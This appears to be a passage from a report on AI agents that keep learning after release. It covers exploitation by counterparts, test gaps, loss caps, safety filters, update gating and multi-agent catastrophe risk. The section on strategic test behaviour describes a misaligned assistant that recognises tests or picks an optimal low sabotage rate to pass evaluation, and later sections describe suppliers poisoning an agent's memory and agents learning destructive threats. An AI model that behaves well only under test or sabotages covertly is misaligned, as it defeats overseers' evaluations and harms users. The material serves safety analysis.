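One possible partner plays A until the learner plays B, then plays C forever. Another plays B until the learner plays A, then plays C forever. A learner that knew which partner it had would earn 2 a round. A learner that doesn't know must guess on its first move, and a wrong guess limits its average to 1. Guessing at random gives it an expected average of 1.5 against either partner, and no strategy guarantees more.

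Loftin and Oliehoek's main theorem covers forgiving partners, since most people would forgive a wrong first move. A partner is forgiving if, whatever has happened so far, a learner that keeps to one action from then on gets an average payoff that approaches a value depending only on that action. They proved that even against forgiving partners, no learning rule can match the best single action in every case.

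In the proof, each side chooses among N actions, and the learner earns 1 if the choices match and 0 otherwise. The partner's plan depends on how the learner explores:

- **The learner eventually settles on one action.** The partner chooses at random until the learner has almost certainly settled. After that, it rewards only the action that the learner was least likely to settle on.
- **The learner never stops switching.** The partner works out how long the learner is likely to keep its current action, and chooses at random for longer than that. It would then start to match the learner, but by that time the learner has almost always moved on.

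With ten actions, the learner earns at most about 0.2 per round on average in either case, although always choosing the right action would have earned it 1. A learner that may or may not settle still earns at least about 0.32 less per round than the best action would have earned.

The partner in the proof knows the learner's rule completely, which few real counterparts do. The partner's plan may also be impossible to compute against a learner that may or may not settle. Loftin and Oliehoek left open whether any computable learner could succeed against every computable forgiving partner.

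Learners have guarantees against partners whose long-run response shows up within a trial of fixed length, but partners that follow some ordinary learning rules don't meet this condition. Suppose the partner in the small game wants the same outcomes as the learner and best responds to the learner's whole record. If the learner has played A for 1,000 rounds, it must play B for just over 1,000 rounds before the partner switches to B. A 500-round trial of B would earn nothing, even though B earns 2 a round in the long run. A three-month pilot of the purchasing agent could mislead the manufacturer in the same way if its suppliers judge it by years of earlier dealings.

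### Releasing the agent changes its counterparts

Even an accurate model of today's suppliers may become inaccurate once the agent is in use. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI developers usually treat the world as a fixed source of data, although other people, firms and programs respond to what developers release. The paper defines the train-test-deploy gap as the difference between an agent's performance on historical data and its performance once others have responded to it.

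Suppose boxes have a list price of $1.00 and records show that a firm opening offer usually wins a 5 percent discount. In tests on those records, the purchasing agent pays 95 cents. Once thousands of manufacturers use the same agent, suppliers anticipate the discount and raise their list prices by 5 percent. The agent still wins its discount but now pays 99.75 cents. A test on the old records would still show a saving of five cents a box.

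Trivedi and colleagues call this kind of exploitation self-undermining, because the harder an agent exploits a pattern, the more reason others have to change it. They imagine rival restaurant-booking agents in 2027 that make phantom reservations to secure tables for their users. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and hundreds of people can't get a table while seats stand empty, even though each agent has performed its own task correctly.

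A developer could try to predict how suppliers will respond to a new agent, but some researchers expect this to fail because no records exist of how suppliers behave when thousands of buyers use one. Suppliers may also change their behaviour because they expect the agent to predict it, and the possible combinations of responses quickly become too numerous to model.

Their argument is mostly conceptual, and they don't measure how large the gap is for any deployed agent. They accept that the gap may stay small for less capable systems and that existing methods will remain effective in narrow domains. The problem also affects frozen agents, but a learning agent is harder to assess because it will respond to the suppliers' changes in turn.

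Trivedi and colleagues propose dynamic evaluation, in which the counterparts adapt to the agent being tested. Adding more fixed tasks, however varied, wouldn't achieve this. The designers would have to choose how the counterparts learn and how deeply they reason about the agent, then check those choices against real behaviour. They would also have to specify which equilibrium they want to measure and make scores comparable between runs. The researchers say no existing approach does all of this. Even a good dynamic test would cover only the kinds of adaptation its designers built in.

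### Agents that behave differently in tests

A test can also mislead if the agent can tell it is being tested. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) analyses a case in which a company runs a coding assistant through 1,000 tests and, if it passes them all, uses it 10,000 times. Before testing, the company puts the chance that the assistant is misaligned at 50%. Misaligned here means that it prefers to write code with security holes. An aligned assistant never writes such code.

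| What a misaligned assistant does | Chance that it passes all the tests | Average number of insecure programs if it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotages 1 percent of tasks, whatever the circumstances | 0.004% | 100 |
| Recognises every test and behaves well only then | 100% | 10,000 |
| Can't recognise tests and plans accordingly | 37% | 10 |

The tests work well in the first case, where an assistant that passes them has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of being misaligned. In the second case, they provide no information about the assistant's intentions.

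The assistant in the third case has to choose one rate of sabotage, p, for both tests and real tasks. If it gains nothing from honest work, it chooses p to maximize the expected number of insecure programs, (1 − p)^1,000 × 10,000p, which is highest at p = 1/1,001. A clean run then lowers the company's estimated probability that the assistant is misaligned from 50 percent to only about 27 percent. With 10,000 tests, such an assistant would still pass 37 percent of the time, but it would write only about one insecure program afterwards. In this model, extra tests reduce the damage but don't make detection more likely.

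If real tasks often contain something that no test could include, a misaligned assistant can behave well until it sees that sign that a task is real, and more tests won't catch it. If instead tests often contain giveaways, the absence of one suggests that a task is real. The assistant may then misbehave during a test that happens to lack giveaways, which gives the company a chance to catch it. Testers may also fail to recognise some kinds of harm, and a strategic assistant would favour those.

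These problems can arise even if the agent doesn't plan to deceive. Kovařík and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tried to prevent simulated organisms from reproducing rapidly by measuring their reproduction in certain episodes. The organisms evolved to reproduce slowly in those episodes and quickly in all the others. An agent that learns from rewards could similarly learn to avoid bad behaviour only in tests if developers penalise it only there.

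The calculations assume that the assistant remembers nothing between tasks, but a learning agent may remember a great deal. After six months, the purchasing agent may have thousands of real invoices in its memory. Even if the developer loads a copy of that memory into the test, the agent might notice that no deliveries arrive and realise it is being tested.

Kovařík and colleagues present their models as simple illustrations. They wrote in 2025 that they knew of no significant harm caused by an AI system undermining a test on its own initiative. But some AI systems can already recognise tests, as Claude Fable 5.2 did when it recalled the paper behind the vending simulation.

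### Guarantees that hold whatever the agent learns

A guarantee that covers every policy the agent could learn still holds when the policy changes. One example is the regret bound for multiplicative weights, which the developer can rely on without simulating any suppliers, provided that the agent uses that rule and can see what each tactic would have earned. But the bound covers only the agent's earnings, so an agent that lies to its suppliers can satisfy it.

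A developer can also cap losses. If payment software outside the agent refuses any order above $2,000 and allows four orders a week, the agent can't spend more than $416,000 a year. This holds even if a supplier has corrupted the agent's memory, as long as neither the supplier nor the agent can change the payment software. The cap doesn't cover harm that involves no payment, such as telling one supplier what another charges.

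The strongest guarantees come from limiting what the agent can do. If it must choose one of 12 approved messages and one of 50 possible prices, it can send only 600 offers. A person could read every one and confirm that none includes a claim to have a lower quote from a competitor. Kovařík and colleagues suggest using formal verification, a mathematical check that software meets a specification, to enforce limits on an agent's actions.

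But actions that are harmless individually can form a harmful strategy. The sellers that learned to punish price cuts were choosing among 15 prices, none of them objectionable on its own. Hiding rivals' past prices from these programs would prevent that form of punishment, but overcharging can arise without it. Tighter limits also restrict what the agent can learn. An agent confined to 600 offers can't discover that a supplier would accept a lower price in exchange for faster payment.

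### Rules for systems that change after approval

Regulators of medical devices and aircraft have long had to decide when a changed product needs a new approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of AI-enabled medical devices submit a predetermined change control plan. According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their effects. FDA reviews the plan with the device, and if it authorises both, the manufacturer can make the changes described without a new submission for each one.

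The FDA's final guidance dates from August 2025. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the guidance sets out when a change still requires a new submission. StarFish Medical, a medical device developer, notes that it covers models that update automatically as well as those that people update. But Healthcare Dive reported in late 2024 that, according to an FDA official, the agency had not yet authorised any adaptive AI-enabled device. Whether it has done so since is unconfirmed.

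This approach works best when a manufacturer can list the likely changes in advance, such as retraining a tumour-detection program to work with a new scanner. Tumours don't change their appearance in response to the program, but suppliers do respond to the purchasing agent. Its developer could plan to update its price estimates every month, but couldn't list every bargaining habit it might pick up from them.

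The EU AI Act contains a similar idea. Under Article 43, a high-risk system that is substantially modified needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. For systems that keep learning, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. Article 15 requires providers of these systems to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and to address any such feedback loops. Providers must also protect systems against data poisoning where appropriate. It is less clear whether these duties cover a counterpart who steers the agent through ordinary bargaining.

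Both articles apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Many such systems were originally due to meet the Act's requirements from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying that date to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety laws.

In its 2024 guidance, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defined learning assurance as the planned steps that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. EASA also said that it would at first accept AI trained on labelled data, but not for the most safety-critical functions.

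In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications that apply the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15, to aviation. 120magl, an aviation website, reports that the draft excludes systems that learn in operation and those whose failure could be catastrophic. EASA still described the specifications as a proposal in a paper for a September 2026 conference (EASA, 2026).

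EASA's draft guidance of June 2026 extends its scope to reinforcement learning and to systems that operate without a person present (EASA, 2026). Including reinforcement learning doesn't mean that systems may keep learning in flight, because developers can use it to train a system and then freeze the system before approval. Consultation on the draft closed on 12 August 2026.

None of these rules on changing systems applies to an agent that negotiates the price of cardboard boxes, so its developer can decide which updates to test and how thoroughly.

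## Which safeguards limit the damage while the agent learns?

Tests before release can't cover everything a learning agent may become, so its developer also needs limits that hold while it learns. The developer can limit how far the agent's behaviour moves from the version it tested, how much the agent can lose, which actions it can take, and how long a bad change stays in use. Each limit blocks some useful lessons along with the harmful ones.

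### Staying close to a tested policy

A developer can keep the agent's behavior close to a policy the developer trusts, called an anchor. In rock-paper-scissors with one point at stake per round, the natural anchor is to choose each move at random with equal probability. No opponent can exploit this strategy, and it earns zero points on average.

Suppose the counterpart seems to play rock 60 percent of the time, and paper and scissors 20 percent each. Paper then earns 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 a round. If the agent shifts a quarter of its play from the anchor to paper, it gains 0.1 a round. But the counterpart's habit could be a trap. The agent now plays paper half the time and rock a quarter of the time, so if the counterpart switches to scissors, the agent loses 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 a round. The agent gains on average only if the chance of a trap is below 0.1/0.35, or about 29 percent.

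*SafeAdapt-Poker* (2026) applies this kind of limit to a whole session of poker. Each departure from the anchor uses part of a fixed budget, so the agent must decide whether to exploit a weakness now or save the budget for a better opportunity. Limiting each hand separately would not be enough, because adjustments that each look reasonable can add up to a large risk. The agent may also keep relying on an old record after the opponent has changed.

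The paper measures distance by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all actions of the new probability times the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one. The quarter shift to paper has a divergence of 0.059, and always playing paper has a divergence of 1.10. A total limit of 1.10 would therefore allow one round of pure paper or 18 rounds of the quarter shift. Against a trap, the single round could lose 1 point and the 18 rounds 4.5 points, so limiting distance is a poor way to limit losses.

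Developers often use the same measure when they train language models by reinforcement learning, subtracting a penalty from the reward that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. The average distance can stay small even when the model's behaviour changes greatly in a rare situation. If the purchasing agent's chance of accepting one peculiar kind of invoice rises from 1 to 100 percent, the divergence for that invoice is 4.6. If one message in 10,000 is such an invoice, the average rises by less than 0.0005. A patient supplier could teach the agent one such exception without changing the rest of its behaviour.

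Slowing the agent's learning has a drawback too. *BL-WoLF*, a paper on limiting losses in zero-sum games, points out that fast learning often brings disastrous early results, while slow learning can let small losses add up to large ones.

### Getting more gain for the same risk

The quarter shift is riskier than necessary. The table compares it with other responses to the player who seems to favour rock.

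| Rock, paper, scissors (%) | Gain per round if the estimate is right | Largest loss per round if it is a trap |
|---|---|---|
| 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 25, 50, 25 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 33.3, 45.8, 20.8 | 0.10 | 0.125 |
| 33.3, 66.7, 0 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| 0, 100, 0 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

The strategy in the third row earns as much as the quarter shift at half the risk. It makes room for the extra paper by cutting only scissors, which does badly against rock, and keeps enough rock to defend against scissors.

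McCracken and Bowling, in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games* (2004), proposed choosing such strategies by capping the possible loss. Among the strategies that could lose no more than the cap against any opponent, the agent plays the one that does best against its estimate of its opponent. With a cap of 0.125, it would play the third row.

An agent can get similar strategies from a restricted Nash response, which assumes that the opponent follows the estimate with probability p and otherwise plays as well as possible against the agent. In this example, the agent stays with equal play while p is below 5/9, uses the strategy in the fourth row when p is between 5/9 and 5/6, and plays only paper above that. Damer and Gini (2017), in *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, note that every value of p has a loss cap that produces the same strategy.

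In other games, an agent that relies on a prediction to earn more when it is right risks losing more when it is wrong. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) illustrates this with matching pennies, measuring how far the agent's payoff falls short of the best it could have earned against its actual opponent. An agent that fully trusts its prediction has no shortfall if the prediction is right, but can fall 2 points short per round if it is wrong. An agent that ignores the prediction can fall 1 point short in either case. For the best strategies between these extremes, the largest possible shortfalls with a right and a wrong prediction add up to 2.

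### Risking only what the counterpart has given away

A fixed cap on the loss in each round still lets losses build up. At 0.125 a round, the agent could lose 125 points over a thousand rounds. McCracken and Bowling's method therefore raises the cap after good results and lowers it after bad ones. It also adds a small, shrinking allowance each round, such as 1/n in round n. After a thousand rounds, the allowances total about 7.5 points, an average of 0.0075 a round. Jeary and Turrini (2023) say in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* that the proof of safety covers only games that go on forever.

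In 2015, Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm published a stricter rule, after first conjecturing that none existed. Under it, an agent can sometimes exploit an opponent without ever putting its guaranteed average payoff at risk. The agent keeps a running total of what the opponent's mistakes have given it and never risks more than that total. To exclude luck, after each round the agent calculates what its own mix of actions would earn on average against the opponent's actual move, subtracts the value of the game, and adds the result to the total.

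This rule never allows any exploitation in ordinary rock-paper-scissors. The agent starts with nothing in its account, so it must choose all three moves equally often. Every move by the opponent then earns zero on average, so the account stays empty. Even if the opponent always plays rock, the agent is never allowed to play paper more often.

*Nash Equilibria of Rock Paper Scissors Variants* (2024) describes a version with a second, weaker kind of scissors. The weaker scissors does as well as ordinary scissors against rock and paper but loses to ordinary scissors, so it is never played in equilibrium. If the opponent plays it against an agent that chooses rock, paper and ordinary scissors equally often, the agent wins two times in three and loses once, gaining on average 1/3 of a point per round that a competent opponent would not have given it.

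The agent can now afford the fourth row of the table, which risks 1/3. Suppose the opponent otherwise favours rock as before:

1. If the opponent plays rock, the agent's expected gain is 2/3, and its balance rises to 1. If the opponent plays anything else, the balance falls to zero and the agent returns to equal play.
2. With a balance of 1, the agent can play only paper. Each rock then adds 1 to the balance and each scissors takes 1 away.
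3. Since rock is three times as common as scissors, the chance that the balance ever falls back to zero is one in three.

One mistake by this opponent therefore gives the agent a 40 percent chance (0.6 × 2/3) of exploiting it permanently. If the opponent made the mistake deliberately as bait, it can win back only the third of a point it gave up.

To stay this safe, the agent must ignore weaknesses that don't hurt the opponent's results against equilibrium play. The rule also needs an exact equilibrium to start from, which nobody can calculate for a game as large as two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, with its roughly 10¹⁶¹ decision points. Jeary and Turrini measure safety against the worst result that the agent's starting strategy could suffer, instead of the value of the game, so that exploitation never lowers the result the agent is guaranteed. Ge and colleagues similarly argue that the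 traditional standard is too strict for games in which any strategy a computer can find is exploitable to some degree.

### Checking a strategy before playing it

*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) puts the safety check after the learning. The program starts from an equilibrium strategy and records how often its opponent takes each action in similar situations. It treats a habit as real only when the evidence shows that it differs from equilibrium play by more than ten percentage points, with at most a 5 percent chance of any false alarm during the session. It then assumes the smallest deviation consistent with the evidence.

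From this cautious estimate, the program calculates restricted responses for several values of p. Before using a response, it calculates how much the best possible opponent could win against it. If that amount exceeds a budget set in advance, the program discards the response and tries a lower p. An opponent that has misled the learner can still make it choose an unprofitable response, but only one within the budget.

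The main test used Leduc hold'em, a simplified poker game, with 24 opponents, 800 hands per session and a budget of 0.15 chips per hand. Half the opponents had one or two glaring weaknesses, and the rest strayed slightly from equilibrium throughout the game. The gains below are averages over the last fifth of the hands.

| Method | Gain per hand | Most that a perfect opponent could win per hand |
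|---|---|---|
| Waits for proof of profit, then exploits fully | 0.034 | Not checked |
| Exploits fully in half the hands | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response with p fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| Li and Huang's method | 0.209 | 0.150 |
| Knows the opponent's strategy exactly | 1.169 | 6.11 |

A fixed p of 0.5 did almost as well as the new method and also stayed within the budget, but no mechanism enforced that limit. On a smaller set of opponents, a fixed p of 0.7 exceeded the budget by 65 percent. The check's main benefit is that the developer doesn't need to guess a safe value of p.

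Li and Huang also tested a bait-and-punish opponent, which first showed a large weakness and then switched to the best reply to whatever the program had learned. The program lost 0.009 chips per hand, compared with 1.25 for a version without the budget. Over 800 hands, that is about 7 chips instead of 1,000. In 36,000 hands against adaptive opponents in three games, the program's expected loss never exceeded the calculated limit by more than the rounding allowance.

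The program was slow to exploit mild weaknesses. Of the 12 opponents that strayed only slightly, it exploited one within 800 hands, five within 2,400 and seven within 5,000. In a larger version of Leduc, it gained nothing from three opponents whose blunders were worth at least 1.3 chips per hand, because the situations where they blundered came up too rarely. Confirming a shift in a habit from 10 to 28 percent takes on the order of a thousand observations, and the purchasing agent would need nearly five years to collect that many from its four suppliers combined.

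An agent may also never see some of the evidence it needs. When a poker player folds, their cards stay hidden, so an agent that learns only from revealed hands gets a biased picture, and more data makes it more confident in the wrong answer. Guo (2026), in *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring*, lets the agent play some hands in a way that reveals more cards, provided that its worst-case loss stays within a limit. In a simulation of a million hands, this raised the agent's guaranteed gain against one folding mistake by 43 percent. A higher loss limit lets the agent learn more, but each equal increase in the limit adds at most as much information as the last. Similarly, when suppliers stop replying, the purchasing agent never learns what price they would have accepted.

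An opponent can also hide a pattern from a program that only counts actions. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) gives the example of a player who repeats rock, paper, scissors in order. The player's totals match equilibrium play exactly, but anyone who notices the order can win every round. Counting actions could miss an attack in the same way. In the steering example with 1,000 rounds, the optimizer played Top 500 times and then Bottom 500 times, so its totals would look like those of a fair coin.

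### Why the guarantees weaken in commerce

In a two-player zero-sum game, the opponent's best play for itself is also the most harmful to the agent, so an equilibrium strategy guarantees the agent a useful minimum payoff. In most commerce, the parties' interests conflict only in part. The guaranteed minimum can then be too low to be useful, or enforcing it can restrict the agent too much to be practical.

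The game with the box supplier shows both problems. A small order always earns the buyer 1, while a large order earns 3 if the boxes are good and 0 if they are cheap. An agent that refuses to risk its guaranteed payoff will place small orders forever, even with an honest supplier. If the supplier can also fail to deliver, which leaves the buyer with −2 whatever it ordered, the guaranteed payoff drops to −2. A large order never does worse than that, so even the strictest cap on losses permits one every week.

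For mixed-motive games where the opponent has no punishing move of this kind, Damer and Gini propose a method with two controls. One sets how much the agent trusts its prediction, rather than expecting the other side to do what is best for itself. The other caps the loss if the other side does whatever hurts the agent most. They don't use loss caps in games where the opponent has such a punishing move. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) extends restricted responses to several opponents, each with its own level of trust. With more than two players, though, which strategy the agent should fall back on is an open question, even in very small games.

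The account of gifts also becomes unreliable outside zero-sum games. In a zero-sum game, whatever the opponent loses by making a mistake goes to the agent. But when a supplier mistakenly shuts its factory for a week, both the supplier and the buyer lose, so there is no gain to record in the account.

Li and Huang's check works because a computer can examine every possible reply in Leduc hold'em, which takes about three milliseconds. No program can examine every email a supplier might write to a language-model agent. A developer can run an automated attacker against the agent, but the amount it takes is only a minimum for what a counterpart could take, and a safety budget must be based on the maximum. Until someone can calculate that maximum for open-ended negotiation, a spending cap outside the agent is a cruder but more dependable limit.

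### Filters that allow for the agent's own learning

A safety filter is software that checks each action before the agent takes it and substitutes a safer one if the action could lead to a failure. Spending caps and lists of approved messages are simple filters. A robot's filter must predict further ahead because a self-driving car, for example, may still be on the road but already moving too fast to stop in time.

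*Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies a self-driving car approaching a person who is either walking or riding a Segway, a small electric scooter that can move much faster. The car updates its estimate of which is true as the person moves. A safety filter that guards only against the more likely possibility may let the car hit someone who does something unexpected, while one that always guards against both keeps the car safe but makes it slow.

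Their filter treats the car's estimate as part of the situation, alongside everyone's position and speed. It then solves a zero-sum game against a person who wants to cause a crash and may move to hide what they are. The filter plans for how quickly the car could learn what the person is and still get out of the way. In one simulation, the person switched between walking and riding movements to stay ambiguous. The car turned left, which led the person to reveal that they were on foot, and then passed safely on the other side.

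The guarantee assumes that the person never acts in a way that fits only possibilities to which the car currently assigns less than a 20 percent chance. The table shows how often the car crashed or left the road in 1,000 simulated trials per setting. The assumption failed in two of the settings, where the person could act in such a way.

| Setting | Trusts the likeliest estimate (%) | Ignores unlikely possibilities (%) | Guards against everything (%) | Deception Game (%) |
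|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model, assumption holds | 11.0 | 3.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Simple model, assumption fails | 16.4 | 3.7 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Detailed model, assumption holds | 40.7 | 31.2 | 22.3 | 5.7 |
| Detailed model, assumption fails | 62.5 | 51.3 | 8.1 | 36.4 |

In the simple model, the learning-aware filter was as safe as full caution while the assumption held, and the car finished in 4.7 seconds on average instead of 6.3. The detailed model had too many variables to solve exactly, so Hu and colleagues trained the filter by reinforcement learning and could no longer prove that it was safe. Full caution was hardly practical there, since the car left more than four in five trials against these adversaries unfinished. But when the person broke the assumption, the learning-aware filter failed more than four times as often as the cautious one.

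A patient counterpart would try to exploit that assumption. In the earlier example of a firm supplier posing as a soft one, two small price cuts lower the agent's estimated probability that the supplier is firm from 50 to 6 percent. A filter with a 20 percent threshold would then stop guarding against a firm supplier until new evidence raised the estimate back above the threshold. Requiring stronger evidence would make this deception harder, but the agent would also take longer to benefit from suppliers who really are soft.

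Applying the idea to negotiation also requires someone to define failure. A program can recognise a collision from the positions of two objects, but it may lack the facts needed to tell whether a message is misleading. Hu and colleagues suggest that their method might in future be applied to manipulative behaviour in generative AI. For the purchasing agent, a filter could limit each order to what the manufacturer could afford to lose if the supplier had built up its good record to deceive the agent.

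### Overnight repairs and gated updates

Libratus, a poker program built at Carnegie Mellon University, beat four leading professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in January 2017. Its makers had calculated its basic strategy on a simplified game that included only some of the possible bet sizes. When a professional bet some other amount, Libratus calculated a reply during the hand, using methods from Brown and Sandholm's *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*. Each night of the 20-day match, it also calculated near-equilibrium play for some of the gaps the professionals had found in its strategy, and added the results.

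The professionals' bets influenced which gaps the program filled, but it calculated the new moves itself rather than learning them from what had worked against those players. A player who pretended to be weak therefore could not have taught it a false lesson. At most, strange bets could have led it to use a night's computing on gaps that hardly mattered.

The purchasing agent can't calculate an equilibrium for email, so its updates have to draw on what suppliers did. Its developer can still separate learning from use:

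1. The agent's policy and notes stay fixed while software records its dealings.
2. A separate copy learns from the records.
3. The developer tests the copy with its new notes loaded, using forged invoices, past incidents and simulated suppliers that adapt.
4. If it passes, the copy handles a small share of real deals alongside the old version.
5. The developer then extends it to everyone or returns to the saved version.

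Cursor's training loop for Composer follows much of this order. Testing updates before release delays good ones as well as bad ones. If an update would stop a trick that costs $5 in each of 100,000 deals a year, each day of testing costs about $1,370.

### Noticing a bad update and undoing it

Suppose a bad update doubles the share of deals that lead to a complaint, from 1 to 2 percent. To detect this with a 5 percent chance each of a false alarm and a miss, the developer needs results from about 1,550 deals. Users who hold a million negotiations a year produce that many in just over half a day. The manufacturer's own agent, with 208 a year, would take more than seven years, so a small firm can't rely on its own statistics.

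Releasing the update to only 5 percent of users lengthens detection to 11 days, but the number of extra complaints by then is about 16, the same as with a full release. A gradual release helps most when complaints arrive late. If they arrive a month after the deal, a full release leads to about 820 extra bad deals during that month, compared with about 41 for the 5 percent release.

A supplier can make detection harder by keeping the damage small. If the complaint rate rises only to 1.1 percent, the developer needs about 112,000 deals to detect the increase with the same confidence. A more sensitive alarm would find the problem sooner, but it would also give more false alarms, and people tend to ignore alarms that are usually false.

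The developer can easily return the agent's weights to an earlier version by reloading a saved copy. Cleaning its memory is harder, because copies of planted text may survive in later notes. The developer may have to restore the whole memory to a date before the attack and then add back lessons from interactions it trusts. It must also remove the suspect records from the training data, or the next update may teach the agent the attacker's lesson again.

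Some effects remain after the manufacturer returns the agent to an earlier version. The manufacturer can't recall a payment that a supplier has already moved, or make a supplier forget what a competitor charges. Rolling back also restores the earlier version's weaknesses, which suppliers may know by then.

A check on each update can also miss a series of small changes. Suppose the developer rejects any update that pays over 0.5 percent more than the previous version for the same boxes. If suppliers steer each of 20 monthly updates into paying 0.4 percent more, every update passes, and the agent ends up paying 8.3 percent more than it did at the start. Comparing each update with the original version would reveal the drift, but if the developer relies on old price records for the original, it can't tell whether the agent is bargaining less firmly or cardboard prices have risen.

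The developer could instead have the original version handle a random 5 percent of deals. Both versions then face the same market, so a widening gap between their prices suggests that the agent's learning is the cause. However, those deals don't benefit from any improvements the agent has learned, and a supplier who knows the original's weaknesses can keep exploiting them. The comparison can also understate the problem if suppliers respond to a more lenient agent by raising their list prices for everyone, because the original version then pays more too and the gap narrows.

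## Could such failures become catastrophic?

If the purchasing agent learns a bad habit, the manufacturer overpays for boxes. A learning agent could cause a catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of a war or a long power grid failure, only if several other conditions held. Capable agents would have to act for rival parties, keep learning while in use, and have power over something vital. A rare dispute with very high stakes would also have to arise, and the agents would have to act too fast or too opaquely for anyone to stop them.

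If each of these five conditions independently had an even chance of holding, the chance of all five holding would be 1 in 32. But they probably aren't independent. For example, a government that fears falling behind a rival has a reason both to let its agents keep learning after release and to let them act without waiting for approval.

### Who has raised the concern

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) sets out a research agenda on how powerful AI systems might fail to cooperate, even if each does what its owner wants. One of its models is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Each driver gains by committing first, for example by visibly throwing out the steering wheel, but if both do so, they crash. Similarly, AI agents or their owners might rush to bind themselves to carry out a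 threat if the other side doesn't give way.

In one of Clifton's examples, if the target of a threat gives in, the threatener gains 5 and the target loses 5. If the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the threatener loses 2 and the target loses 10. In a single dispute, the threatener gains nothing by carrying out the threat, so the target may not believe it. Over repeated disputes, however, an agent can make its threats credible by carrying them out. Losing 2 once is worthwhile if it makes even one later target give in, so an agent that learns from many disputes could learn to carry out threats that hurt both sides.

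Clifton also asks, but doesn't answer, whether ordinary adversarial training would find a tendency to make destructive threats. In such training, developers search for situations in which an agent behaves badly and train it to behave better. A search that examines one agent at a time could easily miss the problem, because an agent's threats may do no damage until it meets a counterpart that has committed to refusing them. Clifton doesn't treat learning after release as a separate risk. The closest case in the agenda is agents that can modify themselves or build successors, which would change what they can credibly promise.

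In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) expect agents that adapt while in use to have a competitive advantage over those that don't. They list selection pressures and destabilising dynamics among seven risk factors.

Selection pressures, including developers' and users' choices about which agents to keep, determine which behaviours survive. Competition could select for aggression, vengefulness and deception, especially if an agent is judged by how it does relative to others. Once released, agents could also keep exploiting each other's weaknesses and forcing each other to fix them, which might produce abilities nobody intended.

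Destabilising dynamics include the feedback loops, cycles and chaos described earlier. As of early 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no chaotic dynamics in the most advanced AI systems. But they warned that a negotiating agent trained against too narrow a range of counterparts could be catastrophically overconfident in a high-stakes dispute. They gave examples to support their warnings but didn't estimate how likely a catastrophe is.

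### How much of this exists today

Agents already act for parties with conflicting interests. Personal agents such as Muse bargain with strangers. According to Hammond and colleagues, groups of AI agents trade assets worth millions of dollars and recommend actions to commanders in battle.

Some coding assistants and agents with memory also learn after release. The idea that such learning will spread to weapons or power grids is an assumption, based mainly on the argument about competitive advantage.

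The evidence on AI's power over vital systems is mixed. Kenneth Payne, who studies defence at King's College London, says in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos". He adds that AI models already advise human strategists and will do so more as they improve. In 2023, members of the US Congress introduced legislation to require human oversight of nuclear decisions. But governments have automated deadly decisions before. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated.

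A person who can stop an automated system might not do so. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an automated US missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. Its operators had one minute to override it but trusted it. Hammond and colleagues point out that rivals may believe a threat only if no person can call it off, which gives the owners of AI agents a reason to remove people from the decision.

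Learning could make it harder for people to step in. Trivedi and colleagues note that developers can change an AI system's behaviour within days, while organisations take months to change and laws can take years. They also imagine radiologists who rely on a diagnostic system and gradually lose the skill to catch its errors. The system then learns from their approval, so its mistakes look confirmed. This scenario is hypothetical, but the 2010 flash crash showed that automated systems can do great damage before people understand what is happening.

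Disputes with enormous stakes, such as wars between states, are rare but do occur. It is much less clear how an agent that has learned from small disputes would behave in one.

### Why small disputes may teach the wrong lesson

Suppose two agents have many minor disputes and, very rarely, a major one. In each, an agent can yield or stand firm. The table shows one agent's payoffs in this invented example. The payoffs for the major dispute are Clifton's payoffs for Chicken multiplied by 100.

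| Agent | Counterpart | Minor dispute | Major dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yields | Yields | 0 | 0 |
| Stands firm | Yields | 1 | 100 |
| Yields | Stands firm | −1 | −100 |
| Stands firm | Stands firm | −0.5 | −1,000 |

In a minor dispute, standing firm is the better choice whatever the counterpart does, but in a major one it is better only if the chance that the counterpart also stands firm is below one in ten. If both agents have learned to stand firm and do so in a major dispute, each loses 1,000, as much as in 2,000 minor clashes.

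Suppose one dispute in 2,000 is major. An agent that handles 208 disputes a year, the same as the purchasing agent's number of negotiations, has a 90 percent chance of meeting no major one in its first year. If it meets none, its records will correctly show that standing firm was always the better choice. More minor disputes would strengthen the habit of standing firm, and the first major one might do so much damage that the agent never gets to apply what it learned.

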